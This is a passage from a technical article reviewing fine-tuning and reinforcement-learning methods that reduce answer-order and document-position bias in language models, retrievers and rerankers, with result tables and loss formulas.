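Broader training may help more. Google's FlanT5 models, which were further trained on more than 1,600 tasks including multiple-choice exams, had distances of only 0.09 to 0.22 on three exams. But the 11B version's distance rose to between 0.38 and 0.44 when it compared pairs of summaries. Liusie and colleagues infer that such training helps mainly on tasks like those the model was trained on. The 3B version's results fit this less well, since its distance stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 on the same summaries. FlanT5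 also reads its prompt without a causal mask, which may explain part of its advantage over Llama 2.

### Training on shuffled options

If a model trains on each question with its answer options in several orders, no letter or position is correct more often than any other. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (Zong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tried this with Llama 2 7B on ARC and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

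| Training | ARC, original order | ARC, right in every order | MedMCQA, original order | MedMCQA, right in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 1.6% |
| Original order only | 51.4% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 14.4% |
| All orders | 67.6% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 26.1% |

Before training, 17% of the ARC questions that the model got right in the original order stayed right in every other order. This share rose to 29% after ordinary training and 71% after training on all orders. On MedMCQA, it rose from 4% to 32% after ordinary training and 56% after training on all orders. Training on all orders therefore helped a great deal, but many answers still depended on the order of the options.

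The comparison favours shuffling, because training on 24 orders of each question also gives the model 24 times as many examples. Some of the 16-point gain in ordinary accuracy on ARC may come from the extra training. On MedMCQA, ordinary accuracy rose by less than 2 points, so better knowledge of medicine explains little of the gain in stability there.

Xue and colleagues trained on every ordering of the answer options, but used only one question in 24 to keep the amount of training constant. This substantially reduced the bias, which supports their view that it comes mainly from the fine-tuning data. They call the method impractical because using every ordering for all the training questions would require too much training, but that objection doesn't apply to the smaller sample they used.

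A version that takes less compute adds only one randomly reshuffled copy of each question to the training data. For the 7B model, it cut the mean shift on MMLU from 7.7 to 2.7 points, while accuracy fell from 54.6% to 54.3%.

### Teaching a model which text belongs to which letter

The same researchers propose a more elaborate method based on a different idea of what goes wrong. A model may recognize the correct text but fail to connect it with its letter, an ability they call symbol binding. They trained four versions of each model, each adding something to the one before. In the Canberra example, with Canberra at B, the versions work as follows:

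1. **Letter only.** The model learns to write "B". This is ordinary fine-tuning.
2. **Letter and text.** The model learns to write "B: Canberra". The loss is the average over all these tokens, so the letter counts for only a small part of it.
3. **Extra weight on the letter.** The loss gains the term 0.1 × (1 − p)² × (−log p), where p is the probability of the correct letter. The term is 0.0001 if p is 90% and 0.059 if p is 30%, so the extra weight falls almost entirely on questions where the model is unsure of the letter.
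4. **A penalty for wrong answers.** For each question, the researchers join a random wrong text to a random letter, such as "A: Perth", and train the model to make this answer improbable.

The penalty in the last version is

max(0, ℓ − log λ)

where ℓ is the average log probability of the wrong answer's tokens and λ is a threshold between 0.0001 and 0.1. With λ = 0.01, a wrong answer whose tokens have a (geometric) average probability of 5% costs log 5, or 1.61, and one at 1% or below costs nothing. Without the threshold, the model could keep lowering its loss by making wrong answers ever less likely. Xue and colleagues call the full method Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF). During testing, the model still writes only the letter.

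The table gives the results on MMLU. For comparison, it includes the single reshuffle and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

| Training | 7B, mean shift | 7B, consistency | 7B, accuracy | 13B, mean shift | 13B, consistency | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 78.9% | 54.6% | 3.8 | 80.5% | 59.2% |
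| Letter and text | 4.7 | 80.5% | 53.8% | 5.6 | 79.8% | 58.6% |
| Extra weight on the letter | 3.0 | 79.8% | 54.4% | 3.1 | 80.9% | 58.7% |
| PIF | 2.7 | 80.8% | 55.0% | 3.0 | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| DPO | 5.0 | 77.5% | 54.5% | 4.9 | 78.2% | 58.4% |
| One reshuffle added | 2.7 | not reported | 54.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Adding the text alone helped the smaller model but made the larger one more biased. Most of the improvement was present once the letter was given extra weight. Adding the penalty for wrong answers then reduced the mean shift by only 0.3 and 0.1 points, but raised accuracy by 0.6 and 1.3 points. On the 7B model, the single reshuffle matched PIF's mean shift, so PIF's only measured advantage was 0.7 points of accuracy.

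PIF narrowed the position gap but barely improved consistency. The gap fell from 20.1 to 8.9 points for the 7B model, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 for the 13B model. Consistency rose by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.5 for the 13B model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model did best when the correct answer was A, but after PIF it did worst at A (49.5%) and best at D (58.4%).

The evidence that symbol binding is the cause is partly circular. The researchers measure binding by consistency, and in 11 of 12 comparisons between the first two versions, the more consistent version had the lower mean shift. But consistency and mean shift both reflect how much the answers depend on order, so they would tend to move together whatever the cause. PIF's wrong answers also never pair the correct text with a wrong letter, although such pairs would train binding most directly.

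### Training without an answer key

Averaging a model's predictions over every order of the answer options removes order effects and is often more accurate than using a single prediction, but it takes 24 calls for a four-option question. Liusie and colleagues train a small "student" model to reproduce this average in one call.

In the Canberra example used earlier to explain PriDe, the larger model, the teacher, gave Canberra an average of 48% over the four rotations, Sydney 30%, and Melbourne and Perth 11% each. The student is trained to match these averages in every order, including the one in which the teacher preferred Sydney. (The researchers average over all 24 possible orders, not just four.) Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these target probabilities and the student's own, and does not require the correct answers to be known.

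The researchers also trained students on an easier task, correcting the teacher's answer from one random order. The table shows results for the largest student, DeBERTa-large (330 million weights). The teachers were Llama 2 7B for the reading questions and FlanT5-11B for judging which of two summaries is more coherent. "Distance" is the 0-to-1 measure of order effects described above.

| Model | Reading, accuracy | Reading, distance | Coherence, accuracy | Coherence, distance |
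|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| Teacher, average of all orders | 68.3% | 0 | 68.9% | 0 |
| Student that copies the average | 47.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% | 0.04 |
| Student that corrects one answer | 68.1% | 0.25 | 66.1% | 0.03 |

Copying worked for the summaries but failed on the reading questions, where three other students scored about 27%, little better than guessing, even though their answers hardly depended on order. The correcting student almost matched the averaged teacher on these questions, but it needed one teacher call per question, and the distance remained at 0.25.

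Training took about 2,000 examples for coherence and 30,000 for reading. If the teacher's probabilities are not available, a developer can estimate the target by sampling the teacher's written answers. For reading, 32 samples per question were enough. But these students can only choose between options, so they replace the language model for one task and do not change its bias.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) train the language model itself, also without an answer key. Their loss measures how much the log probability of each option varies when the options are reordered. A model could reduce this variation to zero by giving every option the same probability, so they add a second term that penalizes evenly spread probabilities. They tune only a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank.

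Averaged over three small models and four benchmarks, the flip rate between the original and the reversed order fell by 52%, and accuracy rose by 20% relative to its starting value. Individual outcomes varied widely, as the results for Llama 3.2 3B show.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, before | After | Flip rate, before | After | RStd, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 51.8% | 53.4% | 51.7% | 13.7% | 10.8 | 17.8 |
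| QASC (school science, 8 options) | 48.9% | 95.1% | 65.4% | 12.6% | 20.2 | 1.3 |
| TeleQnA (telecommunications) | 45.4% | 38.3% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 10.1 | 20.0 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 37.0% | 32.1% | 81.3% | 21.2% | 31.8 | 0.5 |

The large gain on QASC is less surprising given that the model already scored 83.7% before fine-tuning when Guda and colleagues averaged its probabilities over up to 24 answer orders. Bias had evidently kept it from choosing many correct answers. On ARC and TeleQnA, answers flipped much less often, but RStd rose sharply, meaning that errors were less evenly distributed. This is the reverse of what one might fear from the bar exam result.

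On MedMCQA, the model's probabilities varied so little between option orders that the variance rounds to zero, yet 21% of its answers still flipped. The leading options must therefore have been almost tied on those questions. Training seems to have reduced the variance by producing these near-ties, which the second term should have prevented. Accuracy fell by 5 points.

The flip rate for Qwen2.5-3B barely changed on three of the four benchmarks. Some published figures also conflict. Phi-2's accuracy on ARC after training is 55.9% in one table and 75.5% in another, so the overall averages may be unreliable.

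### Training on prompts without an order

Set-Based Prompting lowers some models' accuracy, and its inventors suspected that this was partly because the models had not been trained on such order-free prompts. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and its chat version on 12,147 MMLU questions in the order-free format. Because the options have no letters, the model's choice is the option whose full text has the highest average log probability per token.

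Cross-entropy, the usual loss for fine-tuning, lowered accuracy. It depends only on the probability of the correct option's text, regardless of how probable the wrong options are. Suppose the correct answer is Canberra, and training raises its average probability per token from 20% to 50%, but raises Sydney's from 15% to 55%. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69, but the model's choice changes from Canberra to Sydney. This can happen if the model learns to quote from the prompt, which makes every option more probable. The problem is less likely when the model answers with a letter, because all the letters are candidates for the same next token, so raising the probability of one leaves less for the others.

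A margin loss worked better because it compares the options directly:

L = max(0, m − (p − max(n₁, …, n_k)))

Here p is the average log probability per token of the correct text, n₁ to n_k are those of the wrong texts, and m is the margin, which the researchers set to 1. If p is −1.2 and the highest value among the wrong texts is −1.5, the difference is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero once the correct text's average probability per token is e (about 2.7) times that of the most probable wrong text.

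With this loss, both versions of Llama 2 did better on order-free prompts than they had on ordinary prompts before fine-tuning. Their accuracy even exceeded the share of questions that the models had answered correctly in at least one of two orders before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on ordinary prompts did worse on order-free ones, so training on the format mattered as well as training on exam questions.

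The MMLU results are weak evidence because Brown and McIlroy measured accuracy on the same questions they had used for training. The gains on CSQA and ARC, which the models had not seen during fine-tuning, are more convincing. The main comparison also shows the fine-tuned models only on order-free prompts, so it leaves open whether ordinary training followed by ordinary prompts would have raised average accuracy just as much.

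Egressy and Stühmer make that comparison with Set-LLM. It makes the same two changes as Set-Based Prompting and also removes the causal mask from the rest of the prompt, so earlier tokens can attend to later ones. Because this changes the computation so much, they first trained the models on about 10,000 general instructions and then on each benchmark. They trained the ordinary models in the table in the same two stages. SIQA is a set of questions about social situations.

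| Model | CSQA, ordinary, average | CSQA, ordinary, right in every order | CSQA, Set-LLM | SIQA, ordinary, average | SIQA, ordinary, right in every order | SIQA, Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.9% | 68.5% | 80.2% | 74.3% | 64.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.5% | 79.1% | 84.9% | 80.9% | 74.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.5% | 64.2% | 76.7% | 71.8% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3% | 74.9% | 83.3% | 77.5% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
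| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 81.5% |

Set-LLM needs only one column per benchmark because its answers are the same in every order. Across the four benchmarks, it beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases. It also beat a majority vote of the ordinary model's answers across orders in 16 of 20 cases, with one call per question instead of up to 24. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for the accuracy that a model loses when it uses an order-free format without such training, at least for models of this size.

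The extra stage of training on general instructions raised Gemma 2B's score on ARC from 57.8% to 65.0% as a Set-LLM, but raised the ordinary model's score by only about one point. Set-LLM's guarantee requires 32-bit arithmetic during testing, because at lower precision the rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

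## Fine-tuning for long documents and ranked lists

A developer can train on all 24 orders of four answer options, but twenty documents have far too many orders to train on them all. For long prompts, developers therefore usually move only the key document, which contains the answer, among the distractors. The methods differ mainly in what they train the model to write when the key document is in a bad position.

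### Two earlier methods

*Never Lost in the Middle* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a Chinese model with 13 billion weights on about 90,000 examples, most of which mixed the relevant documents with distractors. The researchers shuffled the documents in half of these examples, so the relevant ones did not always come first, and varied prompt length up to 8,000 tokens. The model learned to repeat the question, give the numbers of the relevant documents, and then write the answer.

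The table shows the results when the researchers left out parts of this training. The first score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The second measures how accurately the model finds the passage that a summary describes.

| Training | Questions about documents | Finding a passage |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 44.6 | 98.5% |
| Without repeating the question | 38.8 | 98.0% |
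| Answer only | 37.8 | 1.3% |
| General instructions only | 8.7 | 7.5% |

With all three steps, the model found the passage about 99% of the time wherever it appeared among 20 passages. This result is less impressive because giving document numbers is direct practice for the task, and without that practice the model almost always failed. The researchers tested position bias better by shuffling the first ten documents of each question, which had been roughly in order of relevance. Their model's score fell by 3.7 points, compared with 17.3 for ChatGLM2-6B, another Chinese model. Without such training, asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to list the relevant documents first lowered its accuracy at finding passages from 77.0% to 63.9%.

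Training data can create a position bias. In CANARD, a set of conversations about a text, the answer to a question often lies close to the answer to the previous one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned FlanT5-large on these conversations in *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* and attribute 80% of the improvement to questions that fit this pattern.

Their remedy uses the model's own answers from before fine-tuning, when it relied less on the pattern. A filter discards poor answers, for example those that differ too much from the correct one. Training then minimizes

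L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_own

where L_target is the usual loss on the correct answers, L_own is the loss on the model's earlier answers, and α is 0.1 or 0.2. Nobody has to specify what the bias is or supply examples without it.

The researchers divided each of ten tests into examples that fit the bias in the training data and examples that do not. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method raised scores on the second group by 0.4 to 2.3 points in nine tests and by 14.1 points in the tenth, a dialogue task. Scores on the first group hardly changed in most tests. On CANARD, the difference between the two groups shrank only from 46.7 to 43.8 points. Fine-tuning did not cause all of that difference, since the original model already scored 34.0 on the first group and 17.3 on the second.

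### Pos2Distill: learning from the best position

Pos2Distill also trains a model on its own answers, but takes them from prompts in which the key document is in a favourable position. *POSITION BIAS MITIGATES POSITION BIAS* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents one version for retrieval, where a single document contains the answer, and another for reasoning, where the model has to combine several documents.

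The retrieval version is based on the observation that a wrong answer can diverge from the right one at a single token. When asked about the first orca in captivity, a model correctly named Wanda if the key document was in one of the first four positions, and wrongly named Moby Doll if it was in any of the other sixteen. The two answers began with the same words and diverged at the first token of the name. When the researchers corrected a wrong token of this kind by hand, the model completed the right answer.

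Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers a question with the key document first, which is usually its best position. Call this prompt P₁ and the answer R.
2. The researchers move the key document to several other positions, typically four, which gives prompts P_i.
3. For each token of R, training compares the probabilities that the original model gives after P₁ with those that the model in training gives after P_i.

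The loss for position i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the examples:

L_i = D( p_original(R | P₁) ‖ p_trained(R | P_i) )

Suppose that at the start of the name, the original model assigns "W" a probability of 70% and "M" 20% after P₁, while the model in training assigns them 20% and 70% after P_i. If the remaining 10% is the same in both, this token adds 0.63 to the loss. Tokens where the two distributions agree add nothing, so training focuses on the few places where position matters.

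The method also gives more weight to positions, and to examples within a position, where the loss is still high. It adds a second loss, the anchoring loss, which preserves the model's performance when the key document is first. The method requires knowing which document contains the answer, but not the answer itself.

### Gains by position and dataset

The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B before and after this training. The first three datasets are question sets with 20 documents per prompt. In the fourth, the model looks up one of 140 key-value pairs, and the columns show accuracy when that pair is at the beginning, the quarter points and the end of the list.

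| Dataset | Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | before | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| | after | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | before | 82.4 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 8.5 |
| | after | 82.6 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| WebQuestions | before | 64.3 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 14.0 |
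| | after | 64.9 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 3.6 |
| Key–value lookup | before | 100.0 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 55.2 | 76.7 |
| | after | 99.8 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 6.6 |

The gap narrowed mostly because performance improved in the weak positions. Performance in the first position fell noticeably only on Natural Questions, by 3.7 points. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on that dataset, losing 2 points in the first position and gaining 8 to 11 in the others. The training set was small, with 300 questions in four positions each.

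Results for simpler versions of the method, using Qwen1.5-7B on Natural Questions, show why the position gap alone is a poor measure of success.

| Training | 1st | 10th | 20th | Average | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| Copying the text of R | 61.7 | 58.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 3.2 |
| Matching the probabilities | 61.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 5.9 |
| With weights | 64.5 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
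| With weights and anchoring | 69.9 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |

Copying the text (ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers) cut the gap to 3.2 points, mainly by making the first position 12 points worse. Matching the probabilities raised the average but made the first position the worst. Anchoring recovered more than 5 of the lost points.

The improvement carried over to longer prompts. After Mistral 7B was trained on prompts with 20 documents, its gap on prompts with 50 fell from 17.8 points to 3.0, and its average accuracy rose from 63.1% to 67.2%. Training on prompts with 50 documents worked better, even when the test prompts had only 20. Average accuracy on those shorter prompts was 77.0%, compared with 69.5% after training on prompts with 20.

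The larger models Wang and colleagues trained had less bias before training. With prompts of about 30 documents, the gap on Natural Questions fell from 8.1 to 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 7.0 to 3.8 for the 32B version. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Most newer models had small gaps when Li and colleagues tested them, although with easier distractors, so the method may help them less.

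### Pos2Distill for reasoning

When an answer depends on two documents, a wrong token is no longer the only problem, because the order of the documents can change the whole line of reasoning. The reasoning version therefore uses complete chains of reasoning as its targets. The model first answers with the two key documents in the last two positions, where it tends to do best. It then learns to write the same reasoning C when they are elsewhere:

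L = −Σ log p(C | P with the documents at positions i and j)

The sum runs over several random pairs of positions. The main experiment used four pairs and 500 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires two to four documents.

To measure the remaining bias, the researchers tested twelve pairs of positions. The documents were next to each other in some pairs, apart in others, and apart in reverse order in the rest. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 26.8% to 38.4% across the pairs, a gap of 11.6 points. After training, it ranged from 46.5% to 51.3%, a gap of 4.8 points.

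LongFaith, a rival method that trains on reasoning examples without moving the documents, raised accuracy almost as much but left a gap of 9.3 points. Much of the accuracy gain therefore comes from practice at this kind of reasoning, and the narrower gap comes from varying the positions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap narrowed only from 4.4 to 3.8 points, although accuracy roughly tripled. Part of that rise may be due to format, because an answer is marked correct only if it follows a set phrase and matches the reference exactly.

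Each version also helped with the other's task, but less than the version designed for that task. When both were tested on the same model, the reasoning version added 7.1 points on MuSiQue and the retrieval version added 3.3.

### Skewed and balanced training data for retrievers

Pos2Distill shows that training can reduce a bias, and a controlled experiment on search models examines where such a bias comes from. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It can have a position bias within a document, typically overlooking information that isn't near the beginning. Many retrievers are trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries in which the relevant text is mostly near the start of the document.

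In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) varied only the training data. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three other models all clearly matched it to the intended part.

They then fine-tuned eight models with up to 1.1 billion weights, using four training sets that differed in where the answers appeared: always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle, always at the end, or evenly divided among the three. Each set had about 40,900 examples and the same mix of document lengths. Four of the eight models use a causal mask, and the models also differ in positional encoding.

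In all eight, the bias followed the training data. The table gives nDCG@10 scores for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three samples of training data. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the retriever places the relevant document nearer the top of its first ten results. The columns show how many characters into the document the answer begins.

| Answers in training | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | Over 500 | Mean |
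|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.574 | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.399 | 0.549 |
| Middle | 0.549 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.514 | 0.628 |
| End | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 0.547 |
| Evenly divided | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.648 |

The researchers measure sensitivity to position as

sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

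Balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the three skewed versions of the same model. No one would use that worst version as a retriever, and the version trained on answers at the beginning is closer to common practice. Compared with that version, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 52% to 86% across the eight models on the test in the table.

Another test moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document. This changed the scores of skewed retrievers by up to 38 points on a 100-point scale, but those of balanced retrievers by less than one point. The skewed retrievers had therefore learned to prefer a position, not just the kind of content usually found there.

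The bias also depended on the models' design. BERT, which has no causal mask, developed no preference for either end of a document when the researchers removed its positional encoding, so a model needs some source of information about position before it can learn a bias from data. Three models kept some of their own positional tendencies. In GPT-2, for example, moving a passage to the end of a document made the document's vector most similar to the query's, even after training on answers at the beginning.

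Standard benchmarks can hide the benefit of balanced data. On three of them, retrievers trained on data with answers at the beginning had an average score of 0.393, compared with 0.345 for those trained on balanced data. In two of the three, most of the relevant text is near the beginning, so the bias helps. On the third, where the relevant text is more spread out, the retrievers trained on balanced data did better.

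### What carries over to generative models

A retriever compares vectors rather than generating text. Its bias depends on where information appears within a document, whereas Pos2Distill addresses bias that depends on where a document appears in a prompt. The percentages from the retriever experiment are therefore weak evidence of how much balanced data would reduce bias in a chatbot.

The four retrievers with a causal mask began as ordinary language models, and training on a few tens of thousands of examples was enough to make them favour the beginning, the middle or the end. The mask biases models towards early tokens, but training can evidently change the direction of that bias. This more general finding is easier to transfer, and it agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues on small networks.

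A retriever's bias also affects the answers of a model that depends on it. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the five passages that each retriever ranked highest and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. With the retriever trained on passages that had the answer at the beginning, the score fell from 64.9 when the answer was in the first 100 characters of its passage to 43.2 when it came after the 500th. With the balanced retriever, it fell only from 63.5 to 60.1. Since Qwen3-8B was the same in both cases, the difference came from the passages it received.

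### Ranked lists

Search systems often add a reranker, a language model that reads the query and the initial results and reorders them by relevance. Position bias makes the reranker less likely to move a relevant passage to the top if it starts near the end of the list. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DebiasFirst, which changes the reranker's loss and training data. DebiasFirst builds on First, a reranker that scores all passages in one step by the probability of each passage's identifier as the next token.

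To measure the bias, the researchers gave First 30,000 shuffled lists of 20 passages and counted how often it moved a passage from input position a to output position b. In shuffled lists, an unbiased reranker would make every such move equally often. The observed frequency ω is high for moves that the bias favours, and the new loss divides by it:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)) / ((r_i + r_j) × ω_i × ω_j)

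The sum covers all pairs in which passage i should rank above passage j. The model's scores for them are s_i and s_j, their correct ranks are r_i and r_j, and ω_i and ω_j are the frequencies of the moves to those ranks. If First moves a passage from position 1 to the top four times as often as it moves one from position 20, then a training example with the best passage in position 20 counts four times as much, other things being equal.

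The second change, position-aware augmentation, shuffles each training list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups. Each passage then appears in several different parts of the list, which independent random shuffles do not guarantee.

The table gives average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, over ten search datasets. The original order comes from the first search, which usually places relevant passages near the top. RankZephyr and ListT5 are earlier rerankers, and the last four rows are variants of DebiasFirst.

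| Reranker | Original order | Shuffled order | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 0.3 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 | 1.3 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| No augmentation | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Position-aware augmentation | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Full DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

Most of the gain in robustness came from shuffling the training lists, which raised the score on shuffled lists by 9.5 points. Position-aware augmentation added another 2.1. Adding the weighted loss as well raised scores by only 0.1 points on shuffled lists and 0.5 on lists in the original order. ListT5 also lost almost nothing when lists were shuffled, but its scores were lower throughout.

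DebiasFirst loses some accuracy when the relevant passage is near the front of the list. RankZephyr did better than DebiasFirst when that passage was in one of the first three positions, and First and ListT5 did better when it was in one of the first four. The average score with passages in their original order still rose, although DebiasFirst scored lower than First on two of the ten datasets, including one of claims about the climate.

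Qiao and colleagues also compared training with a training-free method that reranks up to 20 shuffled copies of a list and combines the results. On one dataset, a single pass of DebiasFirst beat First with this method for all 20 shuffles they tried, and on another for 17 of 20. Combining several passes also improved DebiasFirst, but by less than it improved First. All these tests used windows of 20 passages, and the researchers leave longer windows, such as 100 passages, to future work.

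## Reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency

The training methods described so far give the model something to copy, such as a correct letter or its own answer from a better order. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the reward can also depend on whether it gives the same answer to a question when the order changes. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added such a reward to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

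### A separate average for each order

As explained earlier, GRPO makes an answer more probable if its reward r is above the average for the same prompt, and less probable if it is below. The strength of this push depends on the answer's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

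Suppose a judge always picks the first of two answers. Every verdict earns +1 when the correct answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Within each order, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and plain GRPO does nothing to correct this most extreme position bias. Zheng and colleagues call this failure to penalize a model that does well in one order and badly in another "permutation-blindness".

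Plain GRPO partly corrects milder biases. If the judge is sometimes right when the correct answer comes second, GRPO encourages those verdicts and discourages the wrong ones. Training on shuffled questions can therefore reduce inconsistency just by reducing errors.

### How PA-GRPO works

Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO) treats different orders of the same question as one group. The group contains both orders for a pair, and the four rotations plus the reverse order, DCBA, for a question with four options. B directly follows A in three of the four rotations, and the reverse order helps break up such patterns. The model writes eight answers to each order, which gives 16 per pair and 40 per multiple-choice question.

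The reward for each answer is

r = correctness + λ × agreement

The correctness reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for length and format. The weight λ is normally 1. For pairs, the method matches each verdict in one order with a verdict in the other. Both earn +1 for agreement if they pick the same content, and −1 otherwise. For multiple choice, an answer earns +1 if it matches the most frequent choice among all 40, and −1 otherwise. If two options tie, all 40 earn −1.

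The second change is that the advantage now uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole group. In the example below, a judge gives four verdicts in each order. The judge is right all four times when the correct answer comes first, but only once when it comes second. The last three columns show the advantages under plain GRPO, with the group-wide average alone, and under full PA-GRPO, leaving out length and format.

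| Verdicts | Number | Correctness | Agreement | Plain GRPO | Group average only | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer first: right, and so is the matching verdict | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Correct answer first: right, but the matching verdict is wrong | 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Correct answer second: right | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Correct answer second: wrong | 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.29 | −1.12 |

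PA-GRPO discourages the wrong verdicts about twice as strongly as plain GRPO does. It also corrects the judge that always picks the first answer. Its verdicts receive rewards of 0 in one order and −2 in the other, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The group average alone would also correct this judge, because the rewards for correctness already differ between the orders.

A weakness of the agreement reward is that it ignores whether the shared choice is correct. With λ = 1, a judge gets a higher total reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one, because two matching wrong verdicts get 0 each, while a right verdict and a wrong one get 0 and −2.

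A right verdict still never earns less, on average, than a wrong one. If q is the probability that the judge is right in the other order, the average advantage in reward of a right verdict over a wrong one is

2 + 2λ(2q − 1)

For λ = 1 this is 4q, which cannot be negative. For λ = 2 it is 8q − 2, so the reward favours the wrong verdict whenever q is below one quarter.

Multiple choice has a similar problem. If most of the 40 answers name the same wrong option, each of those answers earns −1 + 1 = 0, and each right answer earns +1 − 1 = 0. The reward then does not distinguish the right option from the model's usual mistake.

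### Results on seven benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The training data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and from the MMLU training questions. They kept only items that Llama answered inconsistently when the order of the answers changed. The plain GRPO baseline had the same training budget and was also trained on questions with the answers in several orders.

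The table shows consistency as percentages. The first four benchmarks test judging, and the other three are multiple choice. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B, before | GRPO | PA-GRPO | Qwen3-8B, before | GRPO | PA-GRPO | Qwen3-32B, before | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 | 56.3 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
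| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 45.5 | 62.6 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 70.2 | 77.3 | 89.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.9 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 84.3 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| GPQA | 40.0 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| ARC | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
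| Average | 43.6 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 |

Plain GRPO, which rewards only correct, well-formed answers, produced most of the improvement. It raised average consistency by 31 points for Llama, 12 for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B. PA-GRPO added 3.4, 5.7 and 0.8 points, respectively.

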